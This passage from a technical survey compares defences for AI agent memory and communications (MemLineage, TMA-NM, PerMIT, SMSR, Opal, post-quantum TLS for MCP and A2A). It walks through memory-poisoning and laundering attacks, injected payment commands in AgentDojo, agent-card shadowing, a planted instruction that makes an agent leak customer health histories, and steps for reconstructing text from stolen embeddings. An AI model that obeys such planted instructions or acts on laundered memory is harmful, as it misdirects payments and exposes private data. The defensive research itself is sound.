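The labels take effect when the agent proposes a sensitive action, such as making a payment, sending an email or running code. A gate outside the model looks up the memory entries that the action's parameters mention. It reads their labels from markers that the library puts around each entry, because the model could be wrong about its own sources. If an untrusted entry supplied an important value, the gate can refuse the action, ask the user, remove the entry and let the agent try again, or replace the value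 with one from a trusted source. The operator can also set rules for individual parameters, such as letting only a trusted bill or a new user request determine who gets paid.

### A valid signature on an attacker's claim

With MemLineage installed, the fake supplier page would go through these steps:

1. The agent retrieves the page. The library stores it as entry A with level 3.
2. The agent writes a summary, "Pay the manufacturer's invoices to account 4471", and signs it with its own key. This is entry B.
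3. A month later, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice. The search returns B but not A.
4. The agent proposes a payment to account 4471.

A system that checks only signatures allows the payment because the agent wrote B, its key is registered, and nobody has changed the text since. Security researchers call this laundering because the summary carries no record of its origin.

MemLineage still has the link from A to B. A was in context when the agent wrote B, so the simplest method gives the link a weight of 1, and B inherits level 3. The gate traces the account number to B and blocks the payment. The agent can still use B to answer a question about supplier news, because answering is not a sensitive action.

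Ouyang and Hou tested the same pattern with an outside vendor's document that the agent summarised in one session and recalled in the next. With signatures alone, the summary counted as trusted, had no recorded parents and led the agent to send the attacker's email. With lineage, the summary kept its link to the document and the gate blocked the email.

### Tests with scripted and real agents

The main test compares three configurations against imitations of AgentPoison and MemoryGraft and against the laundering attack:

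| Defence | AgentPoison-style | MemoryGraft-style | Laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Signatures and Merkle log | blocked | succeeds | succeeds |
| Full MemLineage | blocked | blocked | blocked |

Signatures stopped the AgentPoison-style attack because its entries came from a writer without a registered key. In the MemoryGraft-style attack, the agent itself signed the entries as they arrived. Ouyang and Hou scripted both the attacks and the agent, so repeated runs give the same result. The reported success rates of 100% and 0% therefore show only whether the mechanism works as designed on one fixed attack, not how often an inventive attacker would succeed.

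Tests with real models give weaker evidence because the models often ignored the attack even without a defence. In the two-session test, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 2 of 10 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. GPT-5.2 never did. With so few trials, the true rate for GPT-5.3-Codex under MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

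Ouyang and Hou also tested six combinations of a banking task and an attack in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks hidden in tool results. The standard attack succeeded in only one of the six without a defence, and also in one with signatures alone. They then made the agent treat records in tool results as trusted instructions, and wrote the attack as a payment command. All six attacks then succeeded without lineage, and none did with any version of MemLineage's gate.

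The six-to-zero result is mostly a test of the gate, because AgentDojo's tasks take place in one session and there is no stored memory whose ancestry the library could track. The benchmark's own correct answers served as the trusted bills. Blocking an attack did not always get the user's task done. The gullible agent completed two of the six original tasks when the gate only refused, and four when the gate could replace the attacker's payee with the one on the trusted bill.

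Signing and storing an entry took 0.21 milliseconds, and checking one took 0.08. Checking and labelling eight retrieved entries took 0.72 milliseconds, a tiny fraction of the time a language model takes to answer. These figures exclude the second language model, which adds a model call to every write if the operator uses it to set the weights.

Log proofs may become slow to generate in a large store. Generating one took 16 microseconds with 16 entries and 299 microseconds with 256, or 18 times as long. The time should only have doubled, because the tree grew from four levels to eight, but it rose roughly in line with the number of entries. At that rate, a proof from a log of 100,000 entries would take about 0.12 seconds. Storing the tree's internal hashes instead of recomputing them should avoid this.

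### How long a chain of summaries can be

Agents often summarise their own summaries, and a judge model may be less certain of the original source at each step. Ouyang and Hou simulated this with link weights of 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1), where K is the step number. The last weight is the lowest, so the untrusted label survives only if the threshold is below that weight. They tried thresholds of 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.90, 0.99 and 1.

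| Steps K | Weight of the last link | Highest tested threshold that kept the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.309 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.216 | 0.10 |

The calculation agrees with the published results. The paper recommends a threshold of at most 0.10 for five steps, but that is only the nearest value tested, and any threshold below 0.216 would work. The introduction gives 0.30 as the limit a single-step test would suggest, but the paper's own one-step results hold at 0.50.

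Even a threshold of 0.10 fails at the eighth step, when the weight drops from 0.106 to 0.074. If the shops' agent condensed its notes every night, the warning about account 4471 would disappear after eight nights. These weights come from a formula, however, and a real judge model could do better or worse.

Giving every retrieved entry a weight of 1 removes the decay, but it also marks harmless notes as untrusted. If the agent recorded a customer's new address while the supplier page was in its context, it might later need permission to send that customer a repaired hearing aid.

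If no link's weight exceeds the threshold, MemLineage treats the note as trusted. Ouyang and Hou show three ways to exploit this: getting the agent to write a note without recording its source, pushing the source's weight down to 0.20 when the threshold is 0.30, and using a five-step chain. All three succeeded with the default settings. Stricter settings stopped them by refusing sensitive actions based on notes without parents, counting every link with a positive weight, and lowering the threshold for long chains. The first setting also blocks a reminder that the user dictated directly, because that note has no parents either.

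### TMA-NM and the case against lineage

TMA-NM, a rival design from June 2026, starts from the claim that attackers can manipulate derivation links as well as text. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways to launder untrusted content. The agent can summarise it in its own words, a trusted tool can repeat it, or the attacker can plant several untrusted items that seem to confirm one another.

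Louck tested these against eight models. They succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 47% against a lineage defence and never against TMA-NM. A smaller test on three models compared two versions of the lineage defence, one that trusts a note of unclear origin and one that does not:

| Policy | Attack success, own summary | Attack success, tool repeats content | Legitimate actions allowed, unclear origin |
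|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage, trusts unclear origins | 78% | 74% | 100% |
| Lineage, distrusts unclear origins | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Louck modelled the lineage defence in these tests on MemLineage but did not use its code. In this benchmark, summarising a page removes the link to it. By default, MemLineage's LangGraph integration treats whatever the agent last retrieved as a parent of the next note, so the link would survive if the agent read the page and summarised it straight away. The link could still disappear if the agent wrote the note without recording a source or if a judge model gave the link a low weight. The 78% therefore applies to lineage systems that lose links, as MemLineage can in some cases.

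The criticism about tools is harder to answer. Suppose the shops use a trusted translation service, and the agent sends it the attacker's French page. The English text then comes from an approved tool. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that attackers can influence what such tools return, and they class the output as only semi-trusted. But they give no rule that makes a tool's output untrusted when its input is untrusted. A rule that a translation service may never determine a payee would stop this attack, but it would not help with a tool that the shops allow to supply account numbers.

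TMA-NM labels each item by the channel it arrived through, and rewording the item never changes the label. A tool's output gets the least trusted label among its inputs, so the translated page stays untrusted. The agent can use an account number from untrusted memory for a payment only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as the shops' supplier register and the bank, or if the user approves that exact payment. The approval names the tool, the payee and the amount, and can be used only once.

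Louck checked the rules by having a program explore all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. A further argument extends the result to larger memories, but part of that argument was done by hand. Each decision takes 1.3 microseconds.

These guarantees also depend on assumptions. Louck assumes that every item gets the right label on arrival, and Ouyang and Hou assume that attackers have not taken over the host or its keys. In tests, one compromised source was not enough to confirm an account number from untrusted memory. But as published, the rule requires confirmation only when an untrusted item suggested the number. If an attacker controlled the supplier register and the number came only from there, TMA-NM would allow the payment.

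The software must also identify which item a value came from. One of Louck's studies used text matching for this, which an attacker could evade by writing the account number in words. TMA-NM is not designed to stop poisoned notes from influencing ordinary answers, so the agent could still recommend the wrong hearing aid.

In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) keep untrusted memory away from the model that makes decisions. That model sees only a placeholder, while a second model without access to tools reads the actual text. A value can reach a sensitive tool only if the user typed it or someone confirmed that exact value. The proof checker Lean has verified this rule for a single user's memory. Jiang and colleagues observed no successful attacks in tests with Trojan Hippo, which plants an instruction through one tool result and activates it in a later session.

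The protection then depends on the confirmation, which a person or a language model can give. If an employee thinks account 4471 looks plausible and approves it, the attacker gets the money even though the theorem still holds. Under PerMIT, the agent can also reuse the approval for later payments of any amount to the same account, while a TMA-NM approval covers only one payment.

### Random samples of memory in SMSR

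In SMSR, the server computes an HMAC tag over each note's text, session number and time, and the agent ignores notes without a valid tag. In Sharma's tests, this cut the success rate of an attacker who writes directly to the database from 93–100% to zero. SMSR does not track where a note's content came from, and it does nothing against poisoned notes that arrive through the agent's normal write path, because the server tags them like any others.

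SMSR limits the effect of such notes by not relying on any one selection of them:

1. It retrieves the 20 most relevant notes with valid tags.
2. It draws 5 of them at random and has the model answer the question from those. It does this five times, with a new draw each time.
3. A second model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins.

If one of the 20 notes is poisoned, each draw has a 5/20, or 25%, chance of including it. The probability that at least three of the five draws include it, giving a malicious majority, is 10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵, or 10.4%. This is SMSR's certificate, an upper limit that assumes the poisoned note misleads the model whenever a draw includes it. The attack's measured success rate was 8.0%. When Sharma used ordinary queries to make the agent write the poison itself, as in MINJA, SMSR reduced the success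 rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The limit rises quickly with more poisoned notes, and an attacker who can publish one page can usually publish three. With three poisoned notes among the 20, a draw includes at least one about 60% of the time and the limit is 68.4%. To bring the limit back down to 10%, SMSR would need to draw from 57 relevant notes, and the shops' agent will rarely have that many about one supplier.

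The proof also requires three malicious votes, but the algorithm picks the most common of three labels. Two malicious votes could therefore tie with two for "neither" if the fifth is for "correct", so an implementation has to settle ties against the malicious answer. The labelling is also weak, because a judge that does not know the manufacturer's real account number can hardly tell that 4471 is wrong.

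A-MemGuard, a defence that compares answers given with and without memory, reduced the attack success rate to 3.8% in the same test, but it has no certificate. SMSR needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and it lowered the share of harmless questions answered correctly from 90% to 85%. Sharma recommends changing the HMAC key every 30 to 90 days. Each change invalidates all earlier notes, so the shops would have to check their old customer notes and tag them again with the new key.

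### Checking what the agent actually did

Some poisoned notes contain only a false claim, with no instruction or account number. A note might read "Confirmed the manufacturer's new account by phone", so that the agent skips the call it would otherwise make. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) presents a defence against such claims.

The software that carries out the agent's actions keeps a separate log of completed safety checks. Each entry names the check and its subject, and has an HMAC tag that also covers the previous entry's tag. An attacker without the key cannot add or change an entry unnoticed. When the agent tries to skip the phone call, the software looks for an entry for a call about that account. If there is none, the agent has to make the call, regardless of what its notes contain.

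Rahman and Kim tested false claims written in inconspicuous language. GPT-4o skipped the safety check in 295 of 300 trials without a defence and in none with Proof-of-Execution Memory. A signature check made almost no difference, because the attacker in these tests had taken over a plugin with permission to write to memory. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B was deceived only 44% of the time, apparently because it often missed what the claims implied. All three models tested are now old, but the defence does not depend on the model's judgement.

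Checking a record of 1,000 events took 1.46 milliseconds. The time grows with the record, reaching 150 milliseconds at 100,000 events, because the software rechecks the whole chain each time. Storing the last verified position would avoid most of that work. Each event takes up about 200 bytes.

The defence covers only the checks that its operator has listed, so it would not stop the agent from paying account 4471 if the shops had never required a phone call. A completed check also counts indefinitely unless the operator sets an expiry date. The record must also identify exactly what was checked. If it shows only that someone called the manufacturer, a call from last year could justify skipping the call about a new account.

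### The cost of post-quantum signatures

An attacker with a large quantum computer could forge MemLineage's Ed25519 signatures on false entries and give those entries any trust level, but would still need a way to put them into the memory store. SMSR and Proof-of-Execution Memory use HMAC with SHA-256, which needs no replacement if the key is long enough. MemLineage's Merkle log needs no replacement either, because it relies only on SHA-256. TMA-NM could also keep its log, which is a chain of hashes, but its labels depend on authenticated connections to tools, and those connections would need post-quantum signatures.

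The table shows what each option would add to a store of 10,000 customer notes:

| Protection | Bytes per note | Change from Ed25519 | 10,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC-SHA256 | 32 | −32 | 0.3 MB |
| Ed25519 | 64 | none | 0.6 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | +2,356 | 24 MB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | +3,245 | 33 MB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | +4,563 | 46 MB |

The shops could easily store 33 MB, and the signatures do not enter the model's prompt. Signature size matters more for systems that log every action. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) describes a platform for medical AI whose records are 320 to 512 bytes. ML-DSA-65 signatures increase them to about 3.6 KB each, so the 100 million records that the platform might collect over several years would take 360 GB.

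At the server speeds Sie measured, checking eight ML-DSA-65 signatures takes about 0.23 milliseconds, less than MemLineage needed for eight Ed25519 signatures on its own test machine.

The shops could use HMAC tags to avoid the larger signatures, unless an outsider had to verify who wrote a note. Ouyang and Hou plan a faster version that tags individual entries with HMAC and signs them in batches, but they have not built it. Switching an existing store to ML-DSA also requires adding every note to the log again, because each log entry is a hash of data that includes the old signature.

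## Encrypting what an agent remembers

Signed notes are still readable, and the shops' agent may keep them on a cloud provider's servers. Encryption would hide them, but the agent has to find the right notes within seconds, which makes memory harder to encrypt than a file of weights.

### Why search needs readable numbers

Agent memory usually consists of short texts, each stored with an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers computed by a separate model, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings near each other. When an employee asks about a customer whose hearing aid squeals, the agent embeds the question, compares the result with the stored embeddings and puts the closest texts into the language model's context.

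With only two numbers per embedding, the question might be (0.6, 0.8), a note about whistling (0.8, 0.6) and a note about an invoice (0.8, −0.6). The agent multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. This gives 0.96 for the whistling note and 0 for the invoice, so the agent retrieves the whistling note. AES would turn the stored numbers into random-looking bytes, and the same calculation on those bytes would be meaningless. Homomorphic encryption allows the calculation on encrypted numbers, but Kurilenko (2026), in *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search*, considers it too slow for a million documents.

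Many operators therefore leave embeddings unencrypted. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) reports that operators often assume an embedding keeps the meaning of a text but not its wording, so nobody can reconstruct the original.

### Recovering text from embeddings

John Morris and colleagues disproved that assumption in 2023 with an attack called vec2text, which in its best setting recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Elaasar and Lopes adapted it to newer commercial embedding models. The attacker needs the stolen embeddings and ordinary customer access to the embedding model:

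1. The attacker embeds millions of public web passages and trains a small language model to turn embeddings back into text.
2. This model makes a first guess at the text behind a stolen embedding.
3. The attacker embeds the guess. A second trained model compares the two embeddings and rewrites the guess.
4. The attacker repeats the correction up to five times, stopping early if the guess gets no closer.

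*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) identifies the repeated correction as the main difference from earlier attacks. Training the attack for OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five GPUs. The attacker can then use the trained attack on any embedding from that model. The table shows how many texts of 60 to 80 characters the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization.

| Embedding model | Health questions | General instructions | Wikipedia | Code |
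|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% | 14.4% | 9.8% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| GTR-base (open weights) | 14.8% | 11.1% | 9.0% | 6.0% |

The health texts were questions people might ask a chatbot, not patient records, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to guess. The shops' notes are often just as formulaic ("moderate loss, left ear"). Most of the inexact reconstructions of ordinary prose were close in meaning, but Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack gets names and numbers right. They also used a fast, simple search for the best wording, so a more thorough search might recover more.

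Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which uses a small leaked sample to learn how to convert the victim's embeddings into those of the attacker's own model. Zero2Text needs no training and no leaked sample. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker queries the victim's embedding model to see which sentences have embeddings closest to the target. All the attacks that the paper reviews need either access to the embedding model or some texts with their embeddings. Keeping the embedding model private therefore helps only until such pairs leak.

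### How Opal answers a question

The shops could encrypt both texts and embeddings and decrypt only the records they need inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). But the provider could still see which records the agent fetches. If the agent reads the same six records before each of a customer's appointments, the provider can link those records to that customer. Records that the agent often fetches together probably concern the same subject.

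*Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) combines a TEE with oblivious RAM (ORAM), a way of reading and writing stored data that hides which item the reader wanted. ORAM arranges encrypted blocks in a binary tree on the provider's disk and assigns each block to a random path from the top of the tree to the bottom. A private table in the TEE lists each block's path.

To read a note on path 3, the TEE fetches one block from every level of that path, although it needs only one of them. It then assigns the note to a new random path, say 11, and later re-encrypts it and writes it back somewhere along that path. If the agent requests the same note again, the provider sees a read of path 11, which looks the same as a read for any other note.

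Suppose an employee asks what Mrs Hall said about her left hearing aid last week. Opal answers in six steps:

1. A language model in a TEE extracts the conditions "Mrs Hall" and "last week".
2. Opal looks these up in a small graph of people, dates, sources and projects, which contains no note texts and fits inside the TEE. This narrows down the candidates.
3. An embedding model in a TEE embeds the question. Opal compares the result with heavily compressed embeddings, also inside the TEE, and picks the best candidates.
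4. It fetches 200 full embeddings from the disk through ORAM and ranks them again. The number is always 200, whatever the question.
5. It fetches the texts of the best ten from a second ORAM store.
6. The language model writes an answer from those ten texts.

The numbers in steps 4 and 5 have to be fixed. If a question about Mrs Hall caused 12 reads and one about a supplier caused 90, the provider could tell the two questions apart without decrypting anything.

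The provider still learns which user is connecting and when, whether the request is a question or a new note, and how long the request and the response are. It could tell that the shops' agent asked a question at 10:04, but not whom it was about. Kaviani and colleagues prove that the provider learns nothing else about the notes or questions. Their proof does not model the timing of requests, and it assumes that the cryptography is secure and nobody has broken into the TEE.

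Opal also detects when the provider restores an old copy of the memory, such as one from before a customer withdrew consent. The user's device keeps a counter that rises by one with each request, and the TEE stores the counter with the Merkle roots of both ORAM stores and an HMAC tag. After such a restore, the stored counter is lower than the device's, so Opal refuses the request. This check also makes the memory unavailable if a crash loses recent updates.

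The assumption about the TEE matters because every request carries the user's secret key. An attacker with a stolen attestation key, like the one Chuang and colleagues extracted, could pose as a genuine TEE, receive the user's key and decrypt their whole memory. The connection that carries the secret key also needs post-quantum key exchange.

### What the protection costs

Kaviani and colleagues compared Opal with an unencrypted version and with a simpler protected design that decrypts the whole memory inside the TEE for every request. They modelled the simpler design on the memory of Google's *Private AI Compute*, a cloud service meant to keep personal data inaccessible even to Google. The test memory held a year of synthetic emails, messages, documents and meetings in 215,000 pieces. The figures for the amount of data read apply to a larger memory of 524,000 entries and exclude ORAM's later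 reshuffling.

| Design | Answering a question | Storing a new item | Data read per question | Infrastructure per user and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted | 2.02 s | 0.36 s | not stated | not stated |
| Opal | 2.27 s | 0.48 s | 12 MB | $1.72 |
| Whole memory decrypted each time | 4.56 s | 6.53 s | 4.8 GB | $32.07 |

The language model takes 1.66 of Opal's 2.27 seconds, so a user would hardly notice the encryption. The ORAM tree uses about 1.6 times as much storage as the simpler design. The costs assume a million users and exclude the language and embedding models, which add about $2 per user to both protected designs.

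Encryption should not affect Opal's accuracy, because the unencrypted version searches in the same way. Opal found the right answer to 57.3% of the test questions, compared with 52.2% for Graphiti, an unencrypted memory system, and about 44% for a search by embeddings alone. But the test suits Opal, because four of the seven question types concern a person, a project, a period or a kind of source, which are the conditions Opal filters by.

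*Compass* (Zhu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to trust a TEE by running the search on the user's own device, while the server only stores encrypted blocks. It links each embedding to its neighbours in a graph. The device starts at a fixed point and repeatedly moves to the neighbours closest to the question. Fetching every neighbour through ORAM would take thousands of round trips, so the device keeps a rough, compressed copy of all the embeddings and uses it to fetch only the most promising neighbours, in batches.

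Searching 8.8 million passages takes about 1.3 seconds, according to Kurilenko. An earlier version of the *Compass* paper reports that its search was as accurate as an exhaustive search of unencrypted embeddings on all four test datasets. The server needed 2.2 to 3.1 times as much memory as the plain embeddings. For 100,000 items, each search transferred 19 MB in eight round trips. Zhu and colleagues warn that the round trips add up when an agent makes a chain of searches for one task.

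The shops may need neither system. Their 10,000 customer notes, with embeddings, take up about 92 MB at the 9 KB per entry implied by the table. The shops' own computer could download the whole encrypted memory each morning and search it locally, so the provider would see one large download a day and learn nothing about individual customers. ORAM becomes worthwhile when the memory is too large to load or the provider has to serve many users from the same machines.

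### Three cheaper choices

Encrypting the disk adds almost no overhead and protects against someone who steals the drive or finds it after disposal. But the operating system decrypts the data for any program with permission to read it, so an intruder who logs in to the running database gets every text and embedding in readable form.

Encrypting the texts but not the embeddings is safer and still lets the provider run the search. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (Bin Junaid, 2026) shows that a small company can afford the encryption. The company's own computers encrypt each file with AES-256-GCM and protect the file's key with ML-KEM-1024. The private keys sit on a separate server that the company runs for €4.49 a month. If the shops protected their notes this way but left the embeddings readable, a thief could still try vec2text on the embeddings.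 Judging by the figures for OpenAI's model, the thief might recover a quarter to a half of the short notes word for word.

The third choice is to add random noise to the embeddings. *MESS* (2026) stores noisy codes beside encrypted data, which allows a search in one round without ORAM. However, the noise makes relevant notes harder to find. Suppose each embedding becomes a 20-bit code, and a relevant note matches the question on 18 bits. Among 10,000 unrelated notes with random codes, about two would match at least as well by chance. If the software then flips each stored bit with a probability of 25%, the relevant note matches on only 14 bits on average, and about 580 unrelated notes do at least as well.

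The search has become nearly useless, yet three-quarters of the bits are still correct. Longer codes would make the search reliable again but would also give an intruder more correct bits. Kurilenko likewise finds that noise damages the ranking long before it protects the text. *MESS* accepts that the server can infer what a text is about from its noisy code. Noise may still prevent word-for-word recovery, but it would be a poor way to hide a customer's illness.

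### Stored attention caches

Some servers also keep a model's attention cache, the numbers the model computed while reading a text, so that the model does not have to process the text again. These caches can reveal even more than embeddings. In Llama-3-8B, part of the first layer's cache depends only on which token is at each position. Anyone with the published weights can compute that part for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, then recover the text without guessing by looking up the values from a stolen cache.

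The cache takes up about 131 KB per token, so a customer history of 1,000 tokens grows from roughly 4 KB of text to 131 MB. Encrypting it still takes little computation. At the AES speed that Asad and Grunseid measured, one processor core could decrypt it in about 9 milliseconds. The server doesn't have to search a cache by meaning, so ordinary authenticated encryption is enough while the cache is in storage.

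### Deleting notes by destroying a key

Encryption also lets the shops delete data they cannot physically erase, such as old backups at a provider. They encrypt each customer's notes with a separate key. When Mrs Hall asks them to delete her data, they destroy her key, and every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once. Keys for 10,000 customers take up only 320 KB, so the shops can keep them all in one well-guarded place.

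Deleting the key doesn't erase the notes if a copy of the key survives. A backup of the key store could restore Mrs Hall's key, so the shops must either exclude keys from long-term backups or let those backups expire quickly. Deletion also fails if someone has already copied the decrypted notes, for example into a log of the model's prompts or the records used to train the shops' own model. Unencrypted embeddings of the notes are another readable copy.

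Summaries are harder to find. The agent might have written "Mrs Hall and two others returned the same device" and stored it under a general key, so destroying Mrs Hall's key leaves that sentence readable. MemLineage's parent links could help find such notes, but only where the software recorded them. The shops would then have to rewrite or delete each note.

Opal derives its encryption keys from one secret per user. If the shops were a single user, destroying that secret would delete the notes on all their customers. Opal also lets individual notes expire, after about a year in the tests, but an expired note stays encrypted on the disk until a new one replaces it. A provider's old disk snapshot may contain the note for longer, and anyone who obtains the secret can decrypt it. Expiry also reduced accuracy over three simulated years, from 56.2% of questions answered correctly when Opal kept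 everything to 51.7%.

### When the agent discloses its own notes

A model can use a note only after it is decrypted, so every retrieved note is readable in the model's context. The same context may contain text from strangers. Mostafavi warns in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) that such text can lead an agent to leak sensitive information.

Suppose a supplier's page contains an instruction for agents to include the customer's full hearing history in every order "for warranty purposes". The shops' agent requests Mrs Hall's history from its memory. Opal hides the request from the provider and returns the correct notes. The agent then sends them to the supplier over an encrypted connection, so the supplier gets her history without anyone breaking the cryptography.

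The gates in MemLineage and TMA-NM check for untrusted content that influences an action. In this case, the sensitive content comes from the shops' own trusted notes, and the supplier may be a legitimate recipient of orders. A gate would also need a rule for what information each recipient may receive. The shops could limit the damage further by giving the ordering agent access only to device models and quantities, so that it has no hearing histories to disclose.

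## Post-quantum encrypted connections between agents

When the shops' agent orders hearing aids, its messages cross networks that neither company controls. Two open protocols define the format of such messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, such as a stock database. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, connects agents to one another. Both rely on TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, so whether an order can resist quantum attacks depends on the TLS software and settings at each end.

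### What MCP and A2A require

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so MCP servers don't have to control who uses them. Remote servers that do use it should follow OAuth 2.1, a common web standard. The agent gets a token from an authorization server, often after a person approves the request in a browser, and sends the token with every call. Anyone who copies the token can use it. To limit the damage, servers must reject tokens issued for a different server and must not pass on the tokens they receive.

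Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires HTTPS for the authorization server and recommends short-lived tokens. It also requires PKCE, which protects the one-time code that the agent exchanges for a token. The agent first sends the hash of a random secret and reveals the secret only during the exchange, so an attacker who intercepts the code cannot use it. PKCE relies on SHA-256 and needs no post-quantum replacement.

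OAuth requires encryption on any connection that carries tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which covers remote connections, only recommends authentication, so a server may use no tokens. In that case, the shops should check for themselves that the connection is encrypted.

A2A is stricter and requires agents in production to use encrypted connections, preferably TLS 1.3. A server must also authenticate every request using the methods it has declared. The five options are API keys, ordinary web logins, OAuth, OpenID Connect and mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity with certificates.

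An A2A agent advertises itself in an agent card, a file that lists its address, skills and login methods. The publisher may sign the card. To do so, it puts the fields in a fixed order and removes unnecessary spaces, so that every program hashes the same bytes. It then signs the result, for example with ECDSA P-256. Clients should check at least one signature before they trust a card.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address. The shops' agent would then send its orders to the attacker. A signature exposes the change if the shops already know the manufacturer's key, but not if they download the key from an address given with the signature. Even a genuine card may contain instructions aimed at the model that reads it.

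Neither MCP nor A2A requires post-quantum key exchange, as *The channel question* points out, and MCP's security rules of July 2026 do not mention it. Operators can still use it, because both protocols accept whatever key exchange the TLS software at the two ends agrees on. A2A's example algorithms for signing agent cards are ECDSA and RSA, whose signatures a large quantum computer could forge. A post-quantum ML-DSA-65 signature would add 4,412 characters to a card in A2A's text encoding.

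### A handshake with hybrid key exchange

TLS 1.3 begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys and prove their identities. With mutual TLS, the hybrid key exchange X25519MLKEM768 and ML-DSA certificates, it works as follows:

1. The shops' agent sends a list of the algorithms it supports and two new public keys, one for X25519 and one for ML-KEM-768. The keys take up 1,216 bytes.
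2. The manufacturer's agent returns its own X25519 public key and an ML-KEM ciphertext, which take up 1,120 bytes. Each side computes two shared secrets, joins them and derives the encryption keys from the result. Both encrypt everything that follows.
3. The manufacturer's agent sends its certificates and signs a hash of the conversation so far with its ML-DSA key. It also asks the shops' agent for a certificate.
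4. The shops' agent checks the certificates and the signature, then sends its own.
5. The agents exchange orders, typically encrypted with AES-256-GCM.

Each side also sends a MAC over the whole handshake, so an attacker cannot secretly remove the hybrid option from the list in step 1. But if one side's software does not support ML-KEM, the two sides may agree on X25519 alone, and the order still goes through. The shops would have to configure their agent to refuse such connections, or at least log them.

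*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) recommends hybrid key exchange because post-quantum schemes have had less scrutiny than RSA and elliptic curves. Researchers broke two candidates, SIKE and Rainbow, late in NIST's selection process, and early ML-KEM software leaked information through side channels such as timing.

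Like other signatures, the certificates are less urgent to replace than the key exchange, so the shops can switch on X25519MLKEM768 now and keep their ECDSA certificates for the time being.

### Why the certificates cost more than the computation

The manufacturer's agent usually sends two certificates, its own and that of the intermediate authority that issued it. The shops' computer already has the root authority's key. With ML-DSA-65, the two certificates contain two public keys and two signatures, and the handshake adds a third signature. These keys and signatures take up 2 × 1,952 + 3 × 3,309 = 13,831 bytes, compared with 320 bytes for ECDSA P-256.

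A sender on a new TCP connection can typically send ten packets of 1,460 bytes, or 14,600 bytes, before it has to wait for an acknowledgement. Adding the 1,120 bytes from step 2 brings the manufacturer's reply to 14,951 bytes, not counting the names and dates in the certificates. The last few hundred bytes have to wait for another round trip, which takes about 80 milliseconds between Europe and the United States. By comparison, one ML-DSA-65 signature and three verifications take about 0.18 milliseconds at the server speeds Sie measured.

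Smaller signatures can keep the reply under the limit. Compression can shorten the names and standard fields in a certificate, but it hardly affects keys and signatures because they look like random data. Leaving out an intermediate certificate that the other side already has would save 5,261 bytes.

KEMTLS, which Peter Schwabe, Douglas Stebila and Thom Wiggers published in 2020, replaces the handshake signature with key encapsulation. The shops' agent encapsulates a secret using the ML-KEM public key in the manufacturer's certificate. Only the holder of the private key can recover the secret and continue the conversation, which proves the manufacturer's identity. Certificate authorities still sign the certificates. If both sides authenticate this way, the basic version needs an extra round trip, which can cancel the time saved.

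In a variant called KEMTLS-PDK, the shops' agent already has the manufacturer's public key, so it can use the key in its first message and the manufacturer doesn't need to send a certificate. The table shows the size of the manufacturer's reply in each case, excluding names, dates and other small fields. All rows except the first use X25519MLKEM768.

| Authentication | Bytes in the reply | Within 14,600 bytes? |
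|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256, with X25519 alone | 352 | yes |
| ECDSA P-256 | 1,440 | yes |
| FN-DSA-512 | about 4,900 | yes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 11,004 | yes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 14,951 | no |
| ML-DSA-87 | 20,185 | no |
| KEMTLS, certificates signed with ML-DSA-65 | 10,874 | yes |
| KEMTLS-PDK, both sides authenticated | 2,208 | yes |

With mutual TLS, the shops' agent also sends certificates, so a complete ML-DSA-65 handshake takes about 30 KB in both directions. That size matters for drones or sensors that reconnect often over slow links. If the shops keep one connection open for 1,000 orders, the handshake adds only 30 bytes per order. TLS can also resume an earlier session without resending the certificates, and operators can raise the 14,600-byte limit on their own servers.

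### The Orange architecture

Budzyn and colleagues, who work at Orange Innovation Poland, combine these connections with systems for identity, permissions and monitoring. Suppose the shops' agent sends its order through a purchasing platform, whose own agent passes it to the manufacturer. Under their design, the order would go through these steps:

1. Each company registers its agent on a permissioned ledger, a shared database to which only approved organizations can write. The entry contains an identifier and the agent's public keys.
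2. A trusted issuer gives the shops' agent a short-lived signed credential for this one task. The agent keeps the credential, while the ledger records whether the issuer has revoked it.
3. An identity service called SPIFFE supplies short-lived certificates, with which the agents open mutual TLS connections.
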